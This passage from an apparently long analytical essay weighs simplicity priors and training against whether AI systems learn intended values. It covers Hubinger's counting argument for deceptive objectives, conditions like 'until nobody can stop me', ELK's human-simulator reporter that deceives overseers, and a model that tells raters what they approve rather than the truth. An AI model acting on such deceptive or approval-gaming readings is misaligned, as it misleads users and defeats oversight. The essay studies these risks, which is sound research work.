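Unlike dates, some conditions never come up in training. Suppose "once nobody can stop me" takes 40 bits to state, on top of the 10-bit clause. "H until nobody can stop me, then *b*" weighs 2⁻⁵⁰ as much as H before training, and still does after ten million labels, because none of the labels comes from a situation where the condition holds. By the Kraft inequality, all such readings combined weigh at most 2⁻¹⁰ as much as H, but training never reduces this ratio. The 40 bits are invented, and the true number could be lower, because H's program probably already contains code for recognising people and what they can do, which the condition could reuse.

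### Proxies that are shorter than H

The Kraft bound covers only programs that contain a program for H. The program for a proxy reading doesn't have to contain one, so it can be shorter than H's and start with more weight.

Suppose a proxy is 50 bits shorter than H. Its prior odds against H are then 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a quadrillion to one. Ten million labels that fit both readings leave these odds unchanged. If the labels contain no mistakes, a single example that separates the two readings rules out the proxy, whatever its prior odds. If each label is right only 90% of the time, each separating example whose label agrees with H multiplies the odds in H's favour by nine, so sixteen such examples put H ahead.

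This works against L, the length-based reading, but not against A, the reading based on the rater's approval, as long as the labels come from the same rater. If a wrong answer fooled the rater, a reading that otherwise follows H must list that answer as an exception, and picking out one answer among ten million takes about 23 bits. Two such exceptions take about 46 bits, nearly enough to cancel a 50-bit head start. Only labels from a better-informed source can favour H over A.

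Nobody has written a program for H or for A, so the 50 bits are only an illustration. A isn't obviously short either, since its program has to specify what the rater knows and what fools them. In practice, A also has to be compared with the whole aligned set. If an acceptable approximation to H is 60 bits shorter than H, it outweighs A by 2¹⁰ to 1, even though H itself doesn't outweigh A.

### The choice of machine

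All these bit counts depend on the machine. The standard answer is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant *c* such that, for every reading R,

$$K_U(R) \le K_V(R) + c$$

Some program of *c* bits makes U imitate V. Given this program followed by the shortest V-program for R, U computes R. R's shortest program on U is therefore at most *c* bits longer than its shortest program on V, and *c* is the same for every reading. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so switching between the two machines can't change any reading's description length by more than a fixed amount.

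That amount may be much larger than the differences we care about. Suppose a reading is 50 bits shorter than its rival on V. The theorem guarantees that it is also shorter on U only if the two imitating programs, one in each direction, total fewer than 50 bits. A ten-kilobyte imitating program has 80,000 bits. Hutter accepts that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical compiler can be arbitrary, and he lists dependence on the machine among the approach's problems.

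We can easily build a machine that favours any reading we like. Given U and a late-switching reading S, we build a new machine that looks at the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, the machine computes S. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input on U. The new machine is still universal because it can run everything U can. S now weighs at least 1/2. H weighs less than 1/2, because its weight is half of what it was on U, so S outweighs H.

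Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes this point with two Python programs. A program that prints 0 for ever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever takes six. The universal prior therefore favours green over grue on what Neth calls a "natural" machine, but the order is reversed on a "gruesome" machine, whose basic operations include the switch. Goodman made the same reply about words when he defined "bleen". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists the grue problem among the open problems of induction and cites arguments that Solomonoff's theory overcomes such problems. Neth thinks the theory doesn't help with grue unless somebody first justifies using a natural machine.

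Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Neth grants that any two universal priors almost surely end up making the same predictions. But he says that after any finite number of green emeralds, we still have no argument for expecting the next one to be green. The reply is even weaker for how an assistant would behave in situations that never occur in training, because the convergence theorem covers only the sequence the learner observes.

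Neth's main argument is that this reply conflicts with another one that defenders also need. No algorithm can compute the universal prior, because none can find the shortest program for every sequence. Defenders answer that we can use approximations, for example by stopping the search for shorter programs after a fixed time. But approximations don't have to converge, for a reason that the philosopher Hilary Putnam found in 1963:

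1. Take any computable way of assigning probabilities to sequences of 0s and 1s.
2. Start a sequence with 0. At each later step, compute the probability of a 1, then add a 1 if it is below one half and a 0 otherwise.
3. A program can produce this sequence, because it can compute the probabilities. Yet the method never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

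Every computable approximation therefore rules out some pattern that a program could produce. If two approximations rule out different patterns, they are not guaranteed ever to agree. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that such priors may even approach maximal disagreement as they learn from the same evidence.

The exact universal prior gives convergence, but no person or AI system can use it. With an approximation, the choice between a natural and a gruesome machine may never stop mattering. We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but Neth answers that this adds assumptions about the world that the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

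A trained network is computable, so its inductive bias can at most approximate a universal prior. Arguments about program length therefore need a reason to use one language rather than another. Under any language that gives H some weight, readings that switch on a date lose weight as labeled days accumulate. The language determines whether H has more initial weight than a given proxy, or than a reading whose switch no label will test.

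### Counting algorithms instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used this framework in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. In a parody argument, they count functions, meaning complete tables of answers, and conclude that networks should overfit. Hubinger replies that we should count algorithms. He imagines infinite strings of random bits on the tape of a universal machine. A program of *n* bits leaves all later bits free, so a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the strings begin with it. Memorising takes more bits than learning a simple pattern, so this count predicts that networks will generalise.

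In the example of four-digit addition, storing the 992 training sums as unrelated facts takes about 14,000 bits, at 14.3 bits per sum, while a program for addition is far shorter in any ordinary programming language. Belrose and Pope suggest that simplicity might still favour overfitting, because an overfitting network can give the same answer to everything outside the training set. Carlsmith finds this implausible, since fitting the training data and then switching to a different function doesn't seem simple. He is right in this case, because a program that adds on the training problems and answers 0 elsewhere has to specify which 992 of the 100 million problems are the training problems. That takes about 18,000 bits if they were picked at random.

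The number of bits a switch adds to a program depends on how briefly the program can describe the boundary. A set of randomly chosen problems has no short description, but a date does. If training lasts 1,023 days, a switch on day 1,024 adds only 31 bits in the code used earlier. A preference for short programs therefore penalizes ordinary overfitting much more than a late switch, so the fact that networks rarely overfit is weak evidence that they will avoid late switches.

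Hubinger then uses the same count to argue that deception could be likely. He assumes, though he admits this isn't very realistic, that a model consists of a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and that aligned and deceptive models differ only in the objective. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits. Specifying that an objective is long-term takes *l* bits, and specifying which one it is takes *b* more. As in the argument that Carlsmith describes, a deceptive model can have almost any long-term objective.

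Suppose *a* is 30, *l* is 20 and *b* is 15. The aligned objective takes *a* = 30 bits, so its weight is 2⁻³⁰. Each deceptive objective takes *l* + *b* = 35 bits, so it has only 1/32 of that weight. But there are 2¹⁵ deceptive objectives, and their combined weight is 2⁻²⁰, which is 1,024 times the aligned objective's. Because *b* cancels out of the combined weight, the deceptive objectives together outweigh the aligned one whenever *l* is less than *a*.

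Late-switching readings can't win in this way, because each of them contains all of H and then adds something. Hubinger's deceptive objectives leave H out, and the deceptive model uses its world model to work out what the trainers want. He assumes the aligned model has this world model too, so its *a* bits only have to pick out H, which the world model already represents. That might take far fewer bits than stating H from scratch. Hubinger says one could contest the assumption that *l* is less than *a*, and his numbers don't settle it.

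Belrose objects that this isn't indifference, because giving short programs exponentially more weight is a substantive assumption about what is likely. Hubinger answers that he assumes only that each bit on the tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. His derivation is correct, but the prior still isn't neutral, because the choice of machine determines which readings have short programs.

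The essay had already objected more generally that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient language, one that assigns short codes to likely hypotheses, then "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood". For any list of probabilities, there is a prefix-free code in which a hypothesis of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up to a whole number, so a hypothesis of probability 1/2 takes one bit and one of probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Every prior, including one that strongly favours S, is therefore a preference for simplicity in some language. So calling H simple gives us no reason to expect it unless we also have evidence that training favours what is short in the language we are using.

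Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in a later discussion that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. There are many goals like "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus", and only one "the goal is helpfulness". But "the goal is" is also a shorter text than "the goal is helpfulness", and if a program stops after the shorter text, whatever is next in memory fills in the goal. Each bit that a specification leaves open doubles the number of ways to complete it, so being shorter and having more completions are the same advantage.

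This equivalence holds for program texts, and Hutter uses it when he pads programs. It doesn't hold for readings, because the count in the parody favours noise while program length favours patterns. Byrnes's example also needs a language in which random bits after "the goal is" usually name a goal, whereas in English they would usually produce gibberish. Whether a network has anything like an empty slot that accepts arbitrary goals is a separate question, and Belrose and Pope argue that training has little reason to produce one.

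Belrose and Hubinger also disagree about whether any of this applies to neural networks. Hubinger calls simplicity a reasonable first approximation to how they learn, because they mostly don't overfit. Belrose expects networks to favour "simple" functions in some sense, but would be "shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* contradicts Belrose in its title. Even if that title is right, Neth's argument still applies, since two approximations can differ forever on the cases that matter here.

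### Programs that take too long

The universal prior doesn't depend on running time, so a 100-bit program that needs a billion years to answer gets the same weight as a 100-bit program that answers at once. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this prior is malign because some short programs simulate whole universes. He argues that intelligent beings inside one of them could work out that somebody was relying on the prior and arrange for their universe to output correct predictions. Once those predictions had enough weight, the beings could replace them with false ones whenever this served their ends.

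Belrose says the universal prior may well be malign in this sense and takes that as a reason not to use it as a model of machine learning.

The *speed prior*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, gives less weight to slow programs. In one version, a program of ℓ bits that runs for *T* steps gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{T}$$

Doubling the running time then lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A program that has to simulate a universe for 2³⁰⁰ steps is penalized as if it were 300 bits longer, which could easily be enough to rule it out.

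The speed prior barely penalizes a late-switching reading. If H takes a thousand steps and checking the date takes ten more, the penalty is about 0.014 bits. The prior can even favor proxies, since counting the words in an answer is much faster than judging whether the answer serves the user.

Deception might take longer to compute than honesty. Byrnes points out that a deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, though he thinks this evidence against deception might be infinitesimal. In the formula above, a system that takes ten times as long loses 3.3 bits. To cancel the 1,024-to-1 advantage in the example of Hubinger's argument, deception would have to take about a thousand times as many steps as honesty. Real networks have a stricter limit. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only so much computation before it produces each word, so a strategy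 that needs more can't run in a single pass, however short its program is.

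## Description length for a learner that already knows human language

One well-known argument is that any program for H must be very long, and a common reply is that the innate part can't take more than a few billion bits. A system that has already learned how people talk and behave may need only a few more bits to specify H, though the same knowledge also shortens the descriptions of H's rivals.

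### How long a description of human values would be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2007 essay about wishes that a program capturing human values would have to be long. In his example, your mother is inside a burning building, and you wish for her to be farther from its centre. A genie that grants exactly this might throw her out of a window. If you add that she must survive, she may come out alive but badly burned. Each repair leaves out something else you care about. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) quotes the essay's central passage. There, Yudkowsky grants that a finite message could describe every judgment a person would make, but argues that it would not be short, because people value many things that don't reduce to happiness or having offspring.

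If the shortest program for H takes a million bits, the universal prior gives that program a weight of 2 to the power of −1,000,000. This weight matters only if misaligned readings are much shorter and no acceptable approximation to H is short. Yudkowsky thinks approximations fail badly. For example, he has suggested that a future designed without regard for boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. That fear is reasonable for a machine that reshapes the world to get the highest possible score, but less convincing for an assistant that answers questions about medicines, where the aligned set includes readings that are wrong about many odd cases.

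The reply about innate values starts from the size of the human genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so takes two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. People's innate values must come from the genome, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. ChatGPT's weights hold over 4,000 times as many bits as the genome, based on the parameter count Arvan gives.

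But this limit is still very high, and it leaves out two things. A genome is a program for a particular machine, which includes a cell, a womb and the laws of chemistry, so its length on an ordinary computer also includes whatever it takes to imitate that machine. The limit also excludes what people learn:

$$K(\text{values}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{experience}) + c$$

Here *c* covers the imitation of biological development. The experience includes everything that shaped the person's judgments, because people have to learn things like how to warn someone about two medicines.

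People disagree about how much of a person's values belongs in the second term. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a child whose parents punish him for trying to steal a cookie. The child could learn either "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". Because he gets caught even when he expects not to, he learns "never steal" and keeps it for life. Yudkowsky answers that the Soviets tried to make new people on the theory that humans have no innate instincts, and failed. Their failure is evidence that values aren't entirely learned, but a large part of them still could be. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution acted on human learning only indirectly, through the genome. If so, the genome mostly describes how to acquire values, and its length doesn't limit how much people acquire.

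### The bits that remain

Let W be a model of human language and behaviour. The *conditional description length* K(H|W) is the length of the shortest program that computes H when it can consult W for free. A program for W followed by this shorter program also computes H, so

$$K(H) \le K(W) + K(H \mid W) + c$$

where *c* is the small cost of joining the two. If W takes billions of bits, K(H) can be in the billions while K(H|W) is tiny. A library's call number can pick out a long book in a dozen characters because the book is already on the shelf.

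Suppose W includes a vocabulary of 50,000 words and information about how people apply each of them. Picking one word takes

$$\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}$$

so "helpful" costs 15.6 bits, however much biology and culture went into its meaning. The trouble is that "pleasing" and "obedient" cost 15.6 bits too. What decides the odds between two readings is the difference between their lengths, and W shortens both. A better model of people could make every human concept cheaper to name without improving H's position at all.

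Suppose twenty of the 50,000 words name readings that fit every training label, and acting on two of them, "helpful" and "useful", would be acceptable. With equal prior weights, the aligned set then has a posterior weight of 10%. The figures are made up, but unlike Arvan's count, this one covers a finite list of readings, which better training examples would shorten. For example, good grades for telling an unwelcome truth and for a justified refusal would rule out "pleasing" and "obedient" respectively.

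Each word in a phrase needs one extra bit to show whether the phrase continues. Adding two words to "helpful" adds about 33 bits, so "helpful until unsupervised" weighs about one ten-billionth as much as "helpful" alone. All the longer phrases that start with "helpful" together weigh exactly as much as the single word, and most of them are gibberish or harmless. So a late-switching reading is again at a disadvantage, although W shortens the description of its condition.

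In Hubinger's argument about deceptive objectives, the *a* bits that specify the aligned objective are K(H|W). If *a* is 15.6 and specifying that an objective is long-term takes 20 bits, the aligned objective outweighs all the deceptive ones together by about 21 to 1. But "long-term" is also in the vocabulary, and if specifying it takes 15.6 bits too, the aligned objective and the deceptive ones together have equal weight.

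There is also more than one way to turn a word into verdicts. In ordinary English, H is "helpful" and the approval reading A is roughly "seemingly helpful". H is shorter by one word, which makes it 100,000 times as heavy. But if the program gets its verdicts by using W to predict what people would say, A is "what raters call helpful" and H is something like "what fully informed raters call helpful". A is then shorter by two words, which makes it ten billion times as heavy. Both ways of describing the readings are natural, so knowing human language doesn't remove the dependence on the choice of machine.

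### Working out what a rater wants

A learner might avoid choosing between such phrases by watching what people do and finding the simplest account of what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why this fails. The paper examines inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. This method usually assumes that people choose the best action apart from random slips, but many human mistakes are systematic.

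They model a person as two parts. A *reward function* R scores each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants. A *planner* *p* turns a reward function into a *policy* π, which lists what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill and bias. The learner knows π perfectly and looks for a pair (*p*, R) with *p*(R) = π.

Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with π, because some planner produces π whatever reward function it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

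Their main theorem is that favouring simplicity doesn't remove such silly explanations. Given a pair that captures our ordinary judgments of what someone wants and where they are irrational, there are degenerate pairs that fit the same behaviour and have shorter descriptions, and another pair of similar length in which the person wants exactly the opposite.

Applied to a rater who grades answers, the degenerate pairs look like this:

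| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| always produces π | zero everywhere | she wants nothing and grades from habit |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | she wants exactly the grades she gives |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | she wants to avoid every grade she gives, and always fails |

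The proof that these are short takes three steps.

1. Start with the shortest pair (*p*, R) that fits. Running *p* on R gives π, so a brief extra instruction turns the pair into π.
2. Another brief instruction turns π into any row of the table. The second row, for example, needs a rule that gives 1 when an action matches π and 0 otherwise, and a search for the largest value.
3. Each row is therefore at most *c* bits longer than the shortest pair, where *c* is the length of the extra instructions. However complicated the rater is, *c* stays the same.

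The opposite reward, −R, can be paired with a planner −*p*, which does with any reward what *p* does with its negative. Then −*p*(−R) = *p*(R) = π, so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits to the description.

Those few bits can still matter under a prior that halves with each bit. If the two reversals take ten bits, the prior favors the rater's real wants over their opposite by 1,024 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann count descriptions within *c* bits of each other as comparable, but this prior does not weight them equally. The degenerate pairs are more of a threat, because they could be thousands of bits shorter than a sensible account of the rater.

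They conjecture that it *is* longer and give arguments for this. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to state how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some participants in another experiment changed their minds about which choice was rational. So a particular account of someone's wants and errors seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. They also cite thousands of years of failure to find a simple recipe, which they grant is not proof. The theorem also depends on the choice of programming language, as every claim about program length does.

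The second row of the table is close to reading A. If a rater approves of a friendly reassurance about two dangerous medicines, the sensible account is that she wanted a correct answer but knew no pharmacology. The degenerate account is that she wanted the reassurance, so it doesn't have to describe her ignorance.

The three-step proof still works when every program can consult W, but access to W does weaken the conjecture. People constantly write about what others wanted and where they went wrong, so "she meant well but didn't know" may take very few bits given W. Armstrong and Mindermann say that people agree about each other's preferences because they share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. No learner can deduce these from observation alone. A model of human language could contain an excellent record of these assumptions,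 but what people write is also behaviour. Treating a rater's statement "I wanted the truth" as evidence of what she wanted, rather than as one more thing she does, is itself a normative assumption.

### Two ways to answer a question

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a similar choice inside an AI system. In its thought experiment, a vault guards a diamond. An AI called the *predictor* is given a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that the video shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predictor's internal calculations represent the tampering, since otherwise its prediction of the video would be wrong. A second component, the *reporter*, reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on easy cases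 where they are sure of the answers.

Two reporters fit this training equally well. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. When a plan fools people, the two disagree, and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the trainers make mistakes even on the easy cases, the simulator fits better, as A does when a rater makes a mistake.

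Whether the simulator or the translator is shorter depends on how the predictor represents the world. The simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, and the length of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's calculations. The rule for "the diamond is in the vault" can be a short search through points in space if the predictor records what is at each one, but it may be very long if the predictor works with atoms or fields.

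Suppose the human model takes a million bits and the questions involve 500 concepts. At 100 bits per concept, the translator takes 50,000 bits, far fewer than the human model, so a penalty on complexity favours the translator. At 5,000 bits per concept, it takes 2.5 million bits, and the penalty favours the simulator. Asking about only one concept shortens the translator, but Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how long the rule for even one concept could become.

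This comparison includes a whole model of people in the simulator's description length. A system that has learned to predict human text already has much of that model, so simulating a person might take only a few more bits. The translator's description also gets shorter if the system has learned to represent the world in human concepts. Both reporters could therefore have short descriptions for a learner with access to W, and the large saving expected from the translator may disappear.

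Christiano and colleagues also try other penalties, including one on computation time. This could favour the translator, because it can look up results the predictor already has, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for every question. But if the training questions require only easy human reasoning, the simulator's computation time stays fixed, and a translator that searches a predictor with 10 trillion variables may be slower. They think penalising computation time is more promising than penalising complexity, since a dataset of harder questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

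Another idea is to penalise reporters that use results from late in the predictor's calculation, where the finished video appears. The counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with it, people will predictably believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet settled whether he will steal it. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can therefore say "safe" before the video appears.

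Another option is to favour reporters that work with only one predictor, since a simulator should work with many. A simulator can get around this by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. If the predictor has a short description, the check adds few bits. Comparing answers across many situations might expose a simulator, but it could learn to keep its answers consistent.

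Later proposals had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* consider rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think possible. Christiano suggested in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that specifying the honest answerer could save at least as many bits as it uses if it also narrowed down the possible models of people. A follow-up written after joint work with him, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to fix some of them.

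All these counterexamples come from a search for the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible system on which it fails, however unlikely that system is. So their results show that a human simulator could win under each penalty, but not how often it would. Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at about 50%.

### Barnett and Yudkowsky

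GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should conclude from this that alignment is easier than they had thought. He agreed that they had never expected an advanced AI to fail to understand human values. His claim was about what they called the value identification problem, which is to produce a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that understands values might still lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answered when people asked, almost as well as an ordinary person, so he thought it was well on the way to being such a function.

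In terms of description length, a short program that queries the model replaces a very long list of values. MIRI considered this possibility before language models were any good. Barnett quotes a page from Arbital, a website with articles on alignment theory. The page suggests that a rule for working out human values from all the available evidence could be much shorter than the values themselves. According to the same page, as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal rule of this kind that survived criticism.

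Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments easily, and that his concern was how to get human values into an AI's preferences. He compared treating better predictions as progress on that problem to being encouraged about a perpetual-motion machine because someone had made smoother ball bearings. He also denied that anyone can simply connect an AI to a function, because the function needs some physical form, such as a person pressing a button, and an AI that pursues button presses may drug the person or seize the button. Barnett answered that he was making a narrow point about specifying values, and that people could keep control of the supervision with the help of other AI tools.

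Yudkowsky's button is a physical example of reading A, and GPT-4's moral answers don't rule it out. But Barnett is right that if H has a short description given what the system already knows, the length of a full list of human values is not a reason to expect training to miss H. Someone who still expects a miss needs a reason to think that training is more likely to produce a rival with an equally short description.

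One commenter on the dispute offered such a reason with an example about growing meat from cells. Alice needs a cell with about 500 specific gene variants but has no way to put them there. Bob tells her the target is now simple because a published computer file lists the right variants. The target is simple for a computer program that can open the file, but Alice's cells can't open it. Similarly, "ask the model what's good" is short in Python on a machine with the model installed, but it may not be short for the process that adjusts an AI's weights. The analogy is weaker for a pretrained language model, because further training adjusts the same network that already contains the knowledge.

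### Representing a reading and acting on it

Carlsmith makes a related point in *Scheming AIs* about the claim that schemers have simpler goals. Any capable model, whether or not it schemes, has to represent honesty, human values and reward in detail. A schemer's goal can therefore be simpler only in the added complexity of "pointing at" a concept, which means connecting a concept the model already has to whatever guides its behaviour. He thinks schemer-like goals probably are simpler in some sense, but he gives this little independent weight. He guesses that the burden of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do substantially outweighs any benefit from simpler goals.

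"Simple" can refer to the length of a goal's description in some language, or to how much of the network it takes to make that goal guide behaviour. The two needn't agree. "Helpful" and "seemingly helpful" differ by one word in English, but we can't tell from the English which takes fewer changes to the weights. And a difference of 16.6 bits produces odds of 100,000 to 1 only if training halves a goal's chances for each added bit. If each bit lowers the chances by less than that, the same difference may hardly matter.

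K(H|W) is the length of the shortest program that specifies H using what the model has learned, so it doesn't show which reading controls the model's answers. A language model might write the correct warning for a careful pharmacist in a story, then give a user the reassurance that raters liked. It would represent both H and A while acting on A. Finding out which reading controls the answers takes measurements on real models. Asking the model whether its answers are truly helpful won't be enough, because a model that follows A would also answer that question in whatever way the rater approves of.

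## Weighting readings by naturalness and by how people learn words

People learn words like "kind" and "helpful" from a limited number of examples, yet most end up applying them in much the same way. They must therefore favour some readings over others, and have similar preferences. Psychologists have tried to measure these preferences. Some philosophers think the world itself makes certain readings better candidates for a word's meaning.

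### A guessing game with numbers

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. Players see one or more accepted numbers and rate how likely other numbers are to be accepted. When the eight players had seen only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9. When they had seen 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 1 if it was a power of two and near 0 if it was not. But "even numbers" and "powers of two except 32" also fit all four examples.

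Tenenbaum explains this with a Bayesian model, which multiplies each rule's prior weight by the probability that the rule gives to the examples. He assumes that somebody draws the examples at random from the numbers the rule covers. If rule R covers |R| numbers and all *n* examples fit it, their probability is

$$p(\text{examples} \mid R) = \left(\frac{1}{|R|}\right)^n$$

He calls this the *size principle*. There are 50 even numbers in the range and 6 powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). One example therefore favours "powers of two" by about 8 to 1, and four examples favour it by

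$$\left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800$$

to 1. If the program accepted every even number, it would be a strange coincidence for four random draws all to be powers of two.

The size principle isn't enough on its own, because it also favours rules that cover too few numbers. "Powers of two except 32" covers five numbers, so the examples favour it over the full set of powers of two by about 2 to 1. A rule that covers only the four examples does better still, at about 5 to 1. The prior has to exclude such rules. Tenenbaum's model gives a nonzero prior weight to only 5,083 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of numbers. Of these, 5,050 are runs of consecutive numbers, and the other 33 are defined by mathematical properties such as being odd or being a multiple of ten.

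With this prior, the model fits people's ratings well (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). Without the size principle, R² falls to 0.74. If the model keeps the size principle but always picks the smallest rule that fits, instead of averaging over rules, R² falls to 0.47.

### Learning what a "fep" is

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) applied the model to words in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. In their first experiment, 22 students saw photographs of one or three objects with an invented name such as "fep", then picked out the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. If the one object is a Dalmatian, "fep" could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Seeing three Dalmatians rules out none of these readings, because each includes all Dalmatians.

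A later experiment tested 36 children aged three to five with toys, using terriers instead of Dalmatians as the animal examples. To check that repetition of the word wasn't responsible for the result, the experimenter named a single object three times in one condition and three objects once each in the other. The table gives the share of objects at each level that people accepted, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

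| Examples | Same narrow kind (Dalmatians) | Same everyday kind (other dogs) | Same broad kind (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one object | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three of a narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one object named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three of a narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

After seeing two more Dalmatians, adults accepted 16% of the other dogs, down from 76%, although both new examples were consistent with the word meaning "dog". When the three examples were different kinds of dog, adults accepted 91% of the other dogs and 4% of the other animals. Results were noisier in an earlier experiment, in which children chose freely among all 24 toys. In that experiment, three examples of an everyday kind did not produce a statistically significant rise in acceptance at that level.

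The prior in this model also comes from people. Xu and Tenenbaum built a tree of categories from participants' ratings of how similar the objects were, and gave zero weight to every set outside the tree. That excludes "dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse" and a grue-like reading that covers dogs until next Monday and cats afterwards. They say some restriction like this is unavoidable. If every set of objects had the same prior weight, the best reading of "fep" would be only the objects already named.

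The experiments support the claim that people combine a narrow prior with the size principle, at least for names of familiar objects. They don't explain where the prior comes from or why an AI system would have the same one. One way to give a machine a similar prior is to write its candidate readings in ordinary language. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) does this even for problems that aren't about language, and argues that language regularises the learner toward natural generalisations.

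### Where the examples come from

The size principle can tell apart two readings that both fit all the data, but only if the examples were drawn from the things the word applies to. In RLHF, the assistant produces the graded answers, whether or not they are helpful, so every reading that fits the grades gives those grades the same probability, and the sizes of the readings don't matter.

*Demonstrations* are different because people choose these answers for being helpful. "Helpful" covers infinitely many answers, so its size has to be the share of answers it covers under some probability distribution, which is one more measure that somebody must choose. Suppose the rater's-approval reading A covers everything that H covers, plus 10% more answers that are convincing mistakes. A hundred demonstrations drawn from H then favour H over A by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000 to 1, because none of them are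 convincing mistakes, whereas about nine should have been if "helpful" meant A.

This works only if the people writing the demonstrations can recognise a convincing mistake. Otherwise their demonstrations will be draws from something like A. The learner also has to treat the demonstrations as draws. A model that learns to imitate them does so in effect, because its training score depends on the probability it gives to the demonstrated answers, and any probability it gives to convincing mistakes leaves less for other answers.

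The same principle gives the wrong result for readings that switch late. Suppose the reading "H until midnight, then nothing is helpful" covers half as much as H. Ten demonstrations from before midnight fit both readings, so the principle would favour the late-switching one by 1,024 to 1. But nobody could have drawn an example from after midnight. If we count only the situations from which examples could have come, the two readings are the same size, so the demonstrations favour neither and any preference between them must come from the prior.

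### Lewis on natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis proposed in the 1980s that the world supplies part of this prior. Any collection of things, however arbitrary, has a property to match, so there are far more properties than anyone has words for. Lewis thought that a few of them, such as mass and charge, are *perfectly natural* and account for real similarities between things. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. On this view, which philosophers call *reference magnetism*, a word means whichever candidate best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. "Plus" means addition and not Kripke's quaddition because both fit past use and addition is more natural.

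Naturalness resembles description length in one privileged language, that of the elite properties. Using naturalness as the measure would answer Neth's complaint that nobody has justified choosing between a natural machine and a gruesome one. But Lewis gave no formula for the weights, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate them for "helpful". A definition of "dog" in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long. Definitions of H and A would be even longer, and nobody knows which would be shorter.

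Naturalness also doesn't seem to settle the meaning of every word. The boundary between "red" and "orange" depends on custom, and if the custom changed, "red" would simply cover different shades. "Helpful" could be a word of this kind.

A more basic problem is that Lewis's proposal is about what words mean, whereas predicting the result of training requires knowing what a learner will do. If he is right, Kripke's sceptic has an answer, and there is a fact about which reading the trainers intended. Lewis also held that reasonable people expect emeralds to be green and not grue, but a network can fall short of that standard. His proposal doesn't imply that training makes natural properties easier for a network to learn.

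### Do evaluative words have a shape?

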